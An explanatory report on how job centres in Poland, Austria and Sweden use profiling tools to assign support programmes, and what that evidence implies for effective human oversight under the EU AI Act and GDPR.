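# What job-centre evidence implies for designing effective human oversight of AI

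## How job centres score jobseekers and what the counsellor decides

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people and helps them find work through local offices called job centres. A counsellor (many studies say "caseworker") meets the jobseeker and decides what the agency will offer: coaching, training, a language course, a subsidy to start a business, or only a website with vacancies. In several countries, a computer now proposes this decision first, and the counsellor accepts or changes it. Job centres are therefore a real example of human oversight of AI, in which a person checks a system's output before it takes effect.

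The computer came in because there is not enough help to go round. Coaching and training cost money, and so do counsellors. In 2014 the average Polish counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, according to the ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite. The Dutch service adopted its tool because it could not afford face-to-face meetings and training for everyone, as Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, report. If a service spends a training place on somebody who would have found work within a month anyway, it has wasted the place, and somebody else may drift into long-term unemployment for want of it. So the agency has to choose who gets a support programme, the general term here for any coaching, training or other help it can assign. (The research literature says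 "active labour market programme".)

### From data to an offer of help

Profiling means using data to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work, or sorting jobseekers into groups by that estimate. The agency collects facts about the person from a form or interview and from its own records. A formula turns these facts into a score. Cutoffs divide the scores into a few categories, each linked to a kind of help. The resulting category or action is the recommendation. The difference between the score and the recommendation matters because a counsellor may see only one of them.

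Not every service works this way. Delobelle and colleagues distinguish administrative profiling, which sorts people by fixed criteria such as age and education, from statistical profiling, which uses a model to predict a person's chance of finding a new job. They class Germany and Switzerland as relying on the counsellor's judgement. Statistical tools date back to the 1990s in the United States, and roughly a third of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, had one according to a 2019 OECD count cited in *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025).

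The score estimates how likely a person is to find work, but the counsellor has to decide whether a programme would help them. The score isn't enough to decide this, because someone with poor prospects may gain a lot from a course or nothing.

### Poland: points and profiles

Poland ran its system from 2014 to 2019. It used 24 questions with fixed answers, each worth a set number of points. The job centre's database supplied eight of the answers, including age, sex, education, length of unemployment and missed appointments, and the counsellor entered the rest during an interview. From the points, the software calculated two variables, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and used them to place the person in one of three profiles.

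The profile determined which help a person could apply for. According to figures from the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 65% of the unemployed were in profile II, which gave access to the widest range of help. The 2% with the best prospects were in profile I, which offered less, although they could apply for a start-up subsidy and the job centre could extend profile II services to them. The remaining 33% were in profile III. They were shut out of every regular programme and could not appeal. They could still join certain optional schemes or outsourced services, but job centres hardly ran any, so most people in profile III were offered no support.

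A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could change it by typing a justification into the software, which logged the change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors did this in 0.58% of cases. But counsellors also used a good deal of judgement when recording the answers, before any profile existed. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work and offered 22 possible replies, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only real problem was the missing address. The ministry advised counsellors to keep the answer options hidden from jobseekers, so jobseekers could not correct the choice.

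### Austria: a second opinion that never went into service

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began work on a "labour market chances assistance system" (AMAS) in 2016. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) set out the undisputed facts in a judgment. AMAS used ten items: age group, gender, group of countries the person came from, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case. It used these to calculate the probability that the person would work a certain number of days within a certain period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

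The AMS intended most support to go to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report. The trade site PPC Land reports in *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* that people in the low group would still have had access to 90 to 95% of the measures, though not to expensive specialised training.

On paper, counsellors had more discretion than in Poland. The AMS presented the result as a second opinion. Counsellors were to use it to start a conversation, and were also to consider factors the model left out, including motivation, debt, addiction and housing. They could correct the calculated value, and the software could not overwrite the correction. If a jobseeker saw their own chances differently, the counsellor had to record that. Delobelle and colleagues note the concern that busy counsellors may come to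 treat the result as the main judgement instead of a second opinion.

Austria never tested this on a national scale. After a trial, the AMS planned to make the tool compulsory from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned its use from that January date unless the AMS could show a proper legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that ruling three years later. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS. It held that the system does not breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, because counsellors still made the decisions.

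Austria does not use the tool today, though published accounts conflict. The AMS deleted the data and the development work in autumn 2020, VOL.AT reports. Its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival, adding that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations of that time. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, nonetheless describes the 2025 ruling in the tool's favour as support for "continued use". When Eurofound recorded the case, the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

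### Sweden: a score behind three recommendations

The Swedish employment service introduced its tool in 2020, after a reform that handed coaching to private contractors and left its own counsellors mainly to decide who qualifies. Rambjer, an economist at Uppsala University, describes how the tool worked in 2022.

The tool took 26 inputs. Jobseekers supplied their age, gender, country of birth, education, any disability, the occupation they wanted, their experience in it and the hours they could work. The agency's records showed their earlier spells of unemployment and earlier programmes. The remaining inputs were the unemployment rate, median income, education level and share of foreign citizens in the jobseeker's postcode area. The designers relied heavily on postcodes because they had little data on individuals, which limited how well the tool could distinguish between neighbours.

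From these inputs a machine-learning model estimated two probabilities, one of full-time work within six months and one of part-time work. The score was simply their sum:

score = P(full-time work) + P(part-time work)

The score ran from 0 to 1 but was not a probability. The software compared it with a cutoff that depended on how long the person had been unemployed. People above the cutoff got the recommendation "Independent Search", which meant looking for work mostly alone with digital tools. People below it got either "Job Search Assistance", which meant coaching from a private contractor, including help with CVs and interviews, or "Intensive Support", which covered training, education and language courses and could include a referral to a local office for a closer assessment.

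For most jobseekers, the cutoff stayed at 0.2 for the first 250 days of unemployment. From 8 September 2022, it stayed there for only the first 180 days and then rose, so a person's recommendation could change as they remained unemployed, even if their score did not. Until the cutoff rose, the only support the tool could recommend was Intensive Support.

The agency reported that 68% of the model's predictions were correct, compared with 57% for random classification. Part of the problem was the data the model learned from. Staff who checked case files by hand found that 20 to 25% contained a note that the person had found work or started studying, which nobody had entered in the register. The agency replaced this version in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

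### One jobseeker, from registration to decision

Karin is a fictional jobseeker in this example, which follows Sweden's 2022 rules. She is 47 and has lost her job at a travel agency. On 1 March she registers online, as she must to apply for unemployment insurance. She enters her details, gives "travel agent" as the job she is looking for, and picks a free slot for a remote meeting, but she cannot choose the counsellor. Suppose the tool gives her a score of 0.31. This is above the cutoff of 0.2, so the recommendation is Independent Search.

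Ten days later the counsellor opens Karin's file. The screen shows the recommendation without the score. The counsellor works through 11 standard questions, partly to find out whether anything, such as a job that starts within 90 days, rules out a programme. Karin mentions that she has had enough of travel and wants warehouse work, which she has never done.

This is the first point at which the counsellor can act, by correcting the data and then rerunning the tool. Suppose the score drops substantially, to 0.24. It is still above 0.2, so the recommendation is still Independent Search, and the counsellor sees no change because the score is hidden.

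The counsellor can now *accept* the recommendation and leave Karin to search for work alone, *override* it and put her on a training course under Intensive Support without needing anyone's permission, or *refer her* to a local office for an assessment in person. Coaching is not open to her yet because she has not been unemployed long enough. Karin's wishes also count, and the counsellor has to hear her reasons if she objects. If she refuses a programme that the counsellor still thinks is right, the case goes to a separate monitoring unit, which can impose a sanction.

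Suppose the counsellor accepts. On 20 September, day 203, Karin has her six-month follow-up with whichever counsellor the booking system assigns. The tool runs again and her score is still 0.24, but the cutoff has started to rise. If it has passed 0.24, the recommendation is now Job Search Assistance. The agency strongly advises counsellors to follow this recommendation, and a counsellor who departs from it, perhaps because Karin has two promising interviews that week, must record a reason. Moving somebody into Job Search Assistance when the tool had recommended something else was harder still, because the counsellor needed a committee's approval. The Swedish counsellor's freedom to decide therefore depended on what the tool recommended and which way the counsellor wanted to move the jobseeker.

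### Terms for what the counsellor does

A reviewer is any person whose job is to check an AI system's output, in a job centre or elsewhere. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the system's recommendation. For example, the September counsellor would override the recommendation by sending Karin back to Independent Search. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override.

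The override rate leaves out some of what counsellors do. If the correction in March had pushed Karin's score below 0.2 and the counsellor had then accepted the new recommendation, human judgement would have changed her treatment without an override. The Polish counsellor who ticked "too much competition" also influenced the result, but this would not appear in the log of changed profiles.

Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without an independent assessment that could have led to a different decision. A counsellor may therefore talk to Karin for half an hour and still be rubber-stamping, if nothing she could have said would have changed the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is one of several causes of rubber-stamping. A counsellor who distrusts the tool but has no time to assess cases independently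 will approve just as many recommendations.

Human oversight is effective when it measurably improves decisions or prevents harm, compared with the system acting alone. Frequent disagreement with the system does not show that oversight is effective. Swedish counsellors did override their tool, and Rambjer estimates that the results were worse on average than if they had strictly followed it.

Such estimates are possible because job centres produce unusually good evidence on human review. Rambjer's data for 2022 cover 130,705 decisions by 892 counsellors, around 147 each, all on much the same question. The agency stored every recommendation, so the records show which assignment each person would have had if no counsellor had intervened. The decisions themselves took some reconstruction from programme starts, referrals and recorded reasons, because no single field held them. Payroll tax records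 show who had full-time work within a year. Jobseekers could not choose their counsellor, so a harder set of cases is unlikely to explain a counsellor's poor results. But no register contains the outcome of the assignment a person did not get. If Karin searches alone and finds a job in June, nobody can observe how she would have fared on the course.

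## What European law requires of the person overseeing

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. It splits the duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. An employment service that commissions its own profiling tool, as Austria's did, is both. The service needs to know whether its tool is high-risk before it can work out what its counsellors must be able to do. The tool is almost certainly high-risk, provided it counts as an AI system.

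### Why jobseeker profiling counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act, which lists the uses that make a system high-risk, does not name jobseeker profiling. The closest entry is point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include "employment and training services" among the services this entry can cover, and a support programme is such a service.

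The draft also defines eligibility broadly, to include the level of service a person receives. Several of its examples concern rationing. A system that distributes limited home-care hours among people who all qualify is high-risk, and so is one that assesses and ranks applications for unemployment support because resources are short. The second example closely resembles profiling in a job centre.

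So the classification is an inference, but a strong one. The inference is easiest to draw for a tool like Poland's, where profile III shut people out of every regular programme. In Sweden, the recommendation determined whether a counsellor needed a committee's approval to offer coaching. In Austria, people in the low group would have lost access to expensive specialised training, although the AMS could have argued that its tool only gave a second opinion and so did not grant or deny anything.

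One of the counter-examples in the European Commission's draft is a system that matches people with the public support services that suit them best. The Commission places it outside point 5(a), but that system works on anonymised data and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. A service may not be able to rely on this example for a profiling tool, which uses a person's age, health and employment history and assigns a category that determines which programmes are open to them.

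Job centres often also use tools that suggest vacancies to jobseekers or candidates to employers. The draft puts these under point 4(a), on recruitment and selection, and mentions caseworkers who "may rely heavily on the system" because they have so many applications to handle. Point 5(a) applies equally when a private contractor does the work, because it also covers systems used on a public authority's behalf.

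A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes the final decision. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and a counsellor at the end of the process does not change that purpose. According to the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Act requires oversight because the system is high-risk, so a service can't use that oversight to argue that the system isn't high-risk.

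The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk. Article 6(3) covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares an assessment. The European Commission rejects the last of these grounds for any system that produces a specific recommendation on a case, because such a recommendation plays "a decisive role". This is the ground a service would be most tempted to use, by saying that the tool merely prepares the counsellor's judgement. The exemption is also never available to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. Predicting whether Karin will have a job within six months is profiling in this sense.

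The one real gap is in which tools the Act covers. It applies to AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer from inputs how to generate an output, and one of its recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Sweden's machine-learning model plainly meets the definition. Poland's questionnaire, which gave fixed points for each answer, probably would not, although it did more harm to the people it placed last than either of the other tools was designed to do. Austria's regression model lies somewhere between them, since people chose the variables but the weights came from data.

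The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, has promised a final version by the end of the year. Supervisory authorities will start from that version when they interpret the law, but it will not itself be law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can depart from it.

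### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards providers need were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

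Tools already in use have longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that is in service before the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Because the 2026 regulation moved related dates, a service that plans to rely on this provision should check the current consolidated text. It should also be wary of assuming that its tool will stay the same until 2030. Sweden replaced its model after about three years, and such a replacement could well be a significant change.

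### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The 2026 reform did not change it, judging by the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including the screens people use, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article doesn't define "effectively". Paragraph 1 requires only that people be able to oversee the system well, which is a weaker demand than requiring oversight to measurably improve decisions. A service could therefore satisfy it even if its counsellors never changed a decision.

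Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Finding people work faster is not part of that purpose. If a tool steers women away from training more often than men with the same prospects, the reviewer is there to stop that. It is much less clear whether the law also requires the reviewer to notice that Karin would gain more from a forklift course than from a CV workshop.

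The same paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which matters for tools that a service presents as advisory. Critics of the Austrian tool expected busy counsellors to treat its second opinion as the main judgement. A provider that can foresee this can hardly defend its design by pointing to a manual that tells counsellors to do otherwise.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, for example a screen that shows how close a jobseeker is to the cutoff. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a minimum length for the interview. In both cases the provider has to think of the measure. A software company with no experience of job centres may not be good at this, but an employment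 service that is its own provider has that experience.

Paragraph 4, the core of the article, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The person overseeing must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A Swedish counsellor in 2022 would have needed to know how little the model improved on random classification and how heavily it relied on postcodes. They would then have some idea when to doubt the model, for instance when a well-qualified person lives in a poor area.

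The person overseeing the system must be able to *remain aware* of automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to people who then make the decision, which is exactly the situation in the job centre.

The overseer must be able to *interpret* the output correctly. Because the Swedish screen hid the score, a counsellor couldn't see whether a jobseeker was just above the cutoff or far above it. Showing the score would not have been enough, because a counsellor could mistake Karin's 0.31 for a 31% chance of finding work.

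The person overseeing the system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to *disregard, override or reverse* its output. The article does not define how these differ, but in a job centre they are different actions. A counsellor who decides not to use the tool doesn't run it for Karin. One who disregards its recommendation reads it, then assesses her afresh, perhaps reaching the same result. Overriding means choosing training when the tool proposed independent search, and reversing means undoing an assignment that has already taken effect.

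Poland's software formally met this requirement, because a counsellor only had to type in a justification to override it. The Swedish rules are harder to reconcile with it, because a counsellor who needed the committee's approval could not decide to override "in any particular situation". The agency could reply that the committee also consists of people, and that counsellor and committee oversee the tool together. That would be fair if the committee answers quickly and sometimes agrees with the counsellor.

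Finally, they must be able to *intervene* in the system's operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. The term "safe state" fits machinery better than a scoring model. In a job centre, it presumably means that counsellors go back to assessing people without a score, which is safe only if they still know how and have the time.

Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and does not apply to job centres. With exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For every other high-risk system, Article 14 requires only that somebody be able to check the output, not that anyone actually does.

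### What the employment service owes the counsellor

Even if a system allows people to oversee it, they may be too junior or too busy to do so. Article 26(2) of the Act therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Authority is the easiest of these to examine, because the service's instructions set out which decisions a counsellor may take alone. Certificates record competence and training. Support is the vaguest term and, in a job centre, possibly the most important. The Act does not mention time, but it is hard to see how a service supports a reviewer who has no time to review. Given the caseloads in Polish job centres, training counsellors in the weaknesses of the profiling software would not have given them more time for each interview.

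Article 26(3), however, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A service could cite it to defend a heavy caseload. The better reading is that the service must still provide support and may only choose how, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

Article 27 will also require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in the assessment how they will implement human oversight. This duty too applies from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send their results to the supervisory authority. The assessment will probably be the first document for an outsider to request when judging a service's oversight.

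### Deciding a case is different from overseeing the system

The Act does not say who in an employment service should oversee the system. The counsellor is the obvious candidate, since nothing happens to Karin until the counsellor acts. But taking part in a decision does not necessarily put someone in a position to oversee the system, and not all of the five abilities in Article 14 fit a counsellor.

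A counsellor can interpret or override a recommendation while working with one jobseeker, but unexpected performance is hard to detect from individual cases. Suppose a factory reopens and the model starts to underestimate the job prospects of people from a handful of nearby postcodes. Each counsellor would meet a few of these jobseekers at most, and would seldom learn months later who had found work. Someone looking at decisions from the whole country might spot the problem in an afternoon. Similarly, a counsellor can set the tool aside for one jobseeker, but only the agency's management can switch it off nationwide.

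A service that names only its counsellors as overseers has covered about half of paragraph 4. It also needs people who see the results across cases and can suspend the tool. Relying only on those people fails too. An analyst at head office who watches a dashboard and never opens a file may oversee the system well but has not decided anything about Karin. Under European data protection law, it matters a good deal whether a person has made that decision.

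### When the score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own, by profiling or otherwise, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Only the last is realistic for an employment service. Consent means little when the person giving it depends on the agency.

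Europe's data protection authorities tried early on to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person, such as a counsellor, confirm each result. Their guidelines require meaningful human involvement, rather than "a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned,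 people would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that understood it would not count as having made a decision.

This test can be applied to a service like Poland's, whose counsellors left the computed profile unchanged in more than 99% of cases. The GDPR replaced older rules during the Polish system's lifetime, so this is a thought experiment about such a service today. The calculation is automatic, and being shut out of every regular programme is surely a significant effect. The remaining condition is that the counsellors draw strongly on the result, and the acceptance rate suggests that they do.

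The service could argue that a high acceptance rate does not prove deference, because people may have looked into the case and agreed with the recommendation. It could add that Polish counsellors shaped the result beforehand by choosing how to record the answers. It could also point out that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas an employment service both produces and uses the score, and so could explain it.

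The argument that the SCHUFA test doesn't apply when a single agency calculates the value and acts on it is weak. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to the AMS tool, which would have worked that way, within weeks of the judgment. The argument that caseworkers exercise judgement when they record answers is stronger, but they record them before a profile exists, without knowing how the answers will affect the person, particularly where the software hides the points. If a service says its caseworkers accept profiles because they agree with them, it would need evidence, such as files that contain reasons and cases where new information led to a different outcome. An acceptance rate alone can't show whether they agree, but a rate of 99% makes it reasonable to ask the service for an explanation.

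The 2025 ruling that AMS counsellors still made the decisions concerned a tool that was never rolled out nationally. The court could examine the instructions counsellors were to follow, but there was no nationwide record of how often they had followed the tool instead. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to a service whose records show that counsellors almost always accept the tool's output.

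Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a counsellor has a real part in making it. The counsellor's involvement does not change the system's status under the AI Act, which requires the service to show that the counsellor is equipped for the task. A service that tells a data protection authority "our counsellors decide" will therefore have to support that claim under the AI Act with training, authority and a usable screen. The GDPR also covers tools that may not be AI, such as a fixed-points questionnaire, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

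### Does it help to be aware of automation bias?

Article 14 is unusual in writing a term from psychology, automation bias, into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the provider has to enable the overseer to be aware of this bias, but no provision requires anyone to reduce it. They also argue that the focus on providers misses much of the cause, since over-reliance depends on both the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and the deployer controls many of those conditions. Enforcement is also difficult because it is unclear what an authority would have to prove.

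The job-centre cases largely support them. A counsellor with more than 200 clients may have attended a course on automation bias and be able to define it correctly. The provider has then done what paragraph 4 requires, but the counsellor still has ten minutes for an interview and still has to justify in writing every departure from the profile, though not agreement with it. Knowing about the bias changes neither the time limit nor the extra paperwork. The omission looks deliberate, because the legislators did require an actual check in paragraph 5.

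Paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so awareness of the bias is one means of achieving a system that people can oversee effectively. If a provider's own tests show that reviewers approve nearly every wrong recommendation, it is hard to argue that people can oversee the system effectively, however many of them have read the warning. Together with the deployer's duty to give support, the requirement of effective oversight comes close to a duty to reduce the bias. This interpretation depends on authorities and courts reading "effectively" strictly, which they have not yet had occasion to do.

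In practice, a direct duty to reduce automation bias would need a way to measure it. A legislator can't simply set a maximum acceptance rate, because reviewers of an excellent tool should accept most of its recommendations, and a quota of disagreements would produce pointless ones. Detecting over-reliance requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and whether reviewers caught them. That work belongs in a technical standard, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that standards draw on research on automation bias.

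A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers both testing for automation bias and the functions that let a reviewer disregard, override or reverse an output. If the final version keeps those tests, a provider that follows it will have to find out how reviewers behave, which Article 14 does not explicitly require. Companies and public bodies have a strong reason to follow such standards, because once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirement.

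The draft gives no such protection yet. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The text on oversight can still change after the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft. A service buying or building a tool now would be wise to write tests for over-reliance into its own contract or specification.

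Article 14 of the Act protects the reviewer's power to override the system and warns against automation bias, or relying on the system too much. Neither the article nor the debate about automation bias deals with relying on the system too little. Yet Swedish counsellors who used their power to override got worse results on average than the tool would have. Those counsellors could meet every requirement in paragraph 4 and still leave jobseekers worse off.

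## Deciding which errors the reviewer is there to catch

Article 14 does not specify which errors an override should correct. A service needs to decide this before it trains anybody or designs a screen, because a counsellor can notice only some of the things that can go wrong with a profiling tool. Karin can tell her counsellor that she no longer wants to sell holidays, but neither Karin nor the next fifty people the counsellor meets can tell her that the register behind the model has missed many people who found work.

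The practical step is to list the ways the tool could be wrong and write next to each one who has both the information and the authority to correct it. For a job centre, the list might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is wrong or out of date | The form gives an occupation the person has left for good | Counsellor, with the jobseeker |
| The tool lacks a fact about this person | A new job starts in three weeks | Counsellor |
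| The tool serves only one of the service's goals | It ranks people by need and ignores who would gain from a course | Management sets the priority, counsellors apply it |
| The forecasts are weak in general | Neighbours get much the same score | The analysts who build and test the model |
| The cutoffs send help to the wrong people | New jobseekers at high risk have to wait | Management |
| The tool treats a group unfairly | Women get a lower score than men with the same record | Management, equality bodies, courts |
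| The software departs from the law | The questionnaire rewards something the law forbids | Ministry, parliament, courts |

If a service can't fill in the last column for some fault, or writes "counsellor" in every row, it has found a gap in its oversight.

### Wrong data and missing facts

Rambjer reports that rerunning the tool at the first meeting changed the recommendation for 5% of the Swedish jobseekers it had already scored at registration. A few scores moved by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that some of the original entries were badly wrong or missing.

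The facts a tool lacks are often mundane. Rambjer read and sorted the reasons Swedish counsellors recorded when they overrode a recommendation for coaching. The table covers people whom counsellors left to search for work alone. It compares the share who found full-time work within six months with a benchmark of 55.6%, the estimated share if the service had picked people to search alone at random.

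| Reason the counsellor recorded | People | Difference from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declines the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

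The benchmark is rough because it describes jobseekers in general, whereas most people the tool recommended for coaching had been unemployed for at least six months. But the differences between the rows are large. The most common reason was also the most reliable, and it took no forecasting skill, because the counsellor only had to ask whether the person had a job lined up. Counsellors did better than chance by a much smaller margin when they relied on their own view of a jobseeker's prospects. When they gave way to jobseekers who didn't want coaching, fewer than one in four of those jobseekers found full-time work.

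Two of the reasons involve little judgement. Company directors and people with help from elsewhere were not eligible for a programme, so the counsellor was applying a rule that the software lacked. Fixing a recurring omission like this is the developer's job rather than the reviewer's. An agency could probably check company boards against a register once, instead of relying on counsellors to notice 448 times.

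### Need and gain

A tool can have every fact right, forecast perfectly, and still leave the most important question open. Rambjer shows this with a simple model of what a place on a support programme is worth. For any one person:

value of a place = a(1 − y) + (1 − a)g

Here y is the person's chance of finding work without help, so 1 − y measures need. The gain, g, is how much the programme would raise that chance. The weight a, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much priority the service gives to need rather than gain. At a = 1 the service helps the people with the worst prospects, even if the help achieves nothing. At a = 0 it helps wherever that adds most to total employment, including people who would probably have found work alone.

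Suppose a course has one place and two candidates. Person A has a 20% chance of finding work without it, and the course would add 2 percentage points (y = 0.2, g = 0.02). Person B has a 50% chance, and the course would add 15 points (y = 0.5, g = 0.15).

- With equal weights (a = 0.5), the place is worth 0.41 if A gets it and 0.325 if B does, so A comes first.
- With a = 0.2, it is worth 0.176 for A and 0.22 for B, so B comes first.
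- The two are level when 0.02 + 0.78a = 0.15 + 0.35a, which gives a of about 0.30.

B therefore comes first only if the service puts less than about 30% of the weight on need. A hundred places for people like A would produce two extra jobs, and a hundred places for people like B would produce fifteen. A tool like Sweden's estimates only y, so it always puts A first. Better data would make it more certain that A's chance is 20% and B's is 50%, but would not help decide whether A should get the place.

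Ranking people by their chance of work is safe if the gain falls steadily as that chance rises, because the person in greater need then also gains more. Otherwise, the right order depends on a, the weight given to need. B should rank above A when B's extra gain, divided by B's extra chance of work, exceeds a/(1 − a). In the example, that ratio is 0.13/0.30, or about 0.43. With equal weights on need and gain, it would have to exceed 1, so B's extra gain from the course would have to be more than 0.30.

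Rambjer contrasts this with pretrial detention, where a judge decides whether to hold a defendant until trial. Detention prevents misconduct by locking the person up, so it prevents the most misconduct when the risk is highest, and a forecast of risk is nearly all the judge needs for that purpose. Training courses don't work like this. Earlier studies generally found that programmes help people with poor prospects more, but those studies compared broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk, and such averages don't settle which person should get the last place on a course.

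This gives the counsellor a real job, but only if management sets the value of *a* first. The Swedish government told its agency to give priority to people at risk of long-term unemployment and also to improve matching on the labour market, but it didn't specify a value for *a*. If several hundred counsellors each choose their own, two people with identical prospects will get different help depending on which counsellor they see. Management should at least state the priority in words, for example: "Give the place to the person with poorer chances unless the course would clearly do much more for the other."

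Counsellors would also need to know something about g, but experience may teach them little about it because they never see how the same person would have done without the course. Estimating it takes randomised experiments or very detailed records. Sweden ran one such experiment to evaluate its coaching programme, randomising the recommendation for people near the cutoffs. Rambjer suspects that in many Swedish overrides, counsellors were trying to send people where they would gain most but misjudged the gain.

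### Can counsellors forecast better than the model?

A counsellor may also override because she thinks the forecast itself is wrong. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) has data to examine how often she would be right, drawn from Germany, where counsellors sort newly unemployed people by their own judgement. The study follows 1,158 people over 25 who lost their jobs in five regions in 2012 and early 2013. At a first meeting, which typically lasted about 50 minutes, the counsellor recorded whether the person would find work within six months. Interviewers from an independent company asked the jobseekers for their own estimate a few weeks later. The statistical forecast came from a random forest trained on data from people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year before. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built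 on a different random part of the data.

Just over 53% of the jobseekers found a job in time, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 53% of the time. The counsellors were right in 59.7% of cases, the jobseekers in 63.0% and the random forest in 64.7%. The differences between the three are not statistically significant, so the ranking could be partly luck, but the figures rule out any large advantage for the counsellors.

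Counsellors and jobseekers made different kinds of errors. Counsellors expected 53% of people to find work, which was almost exactly the right share, but they were often wrong about which people would. The jobseekers were much too optimistic. Nearly half said they were 100% certain of getting a job, and about 80% thought it more likely than not. Even so, their predictions were slightly better than the counsellors' at distinguishing those who found work from those who didn't.

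Some of this may be unfair to the counsellors, who made their assessments earlier than the jobseekers did, sometimes during a previous spell of unemployment. But the results were similar when the researchers kept only recent assessments.

For the design of oversight, it matters more whether a counsellor knows something that the model doesn't. Van den Berg and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes each combination of forecasts could account for:

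| Forecasts used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 8.4% |
| Random forest and counsellor | 10.2% |
| Random forest and jobseeker | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.0% |

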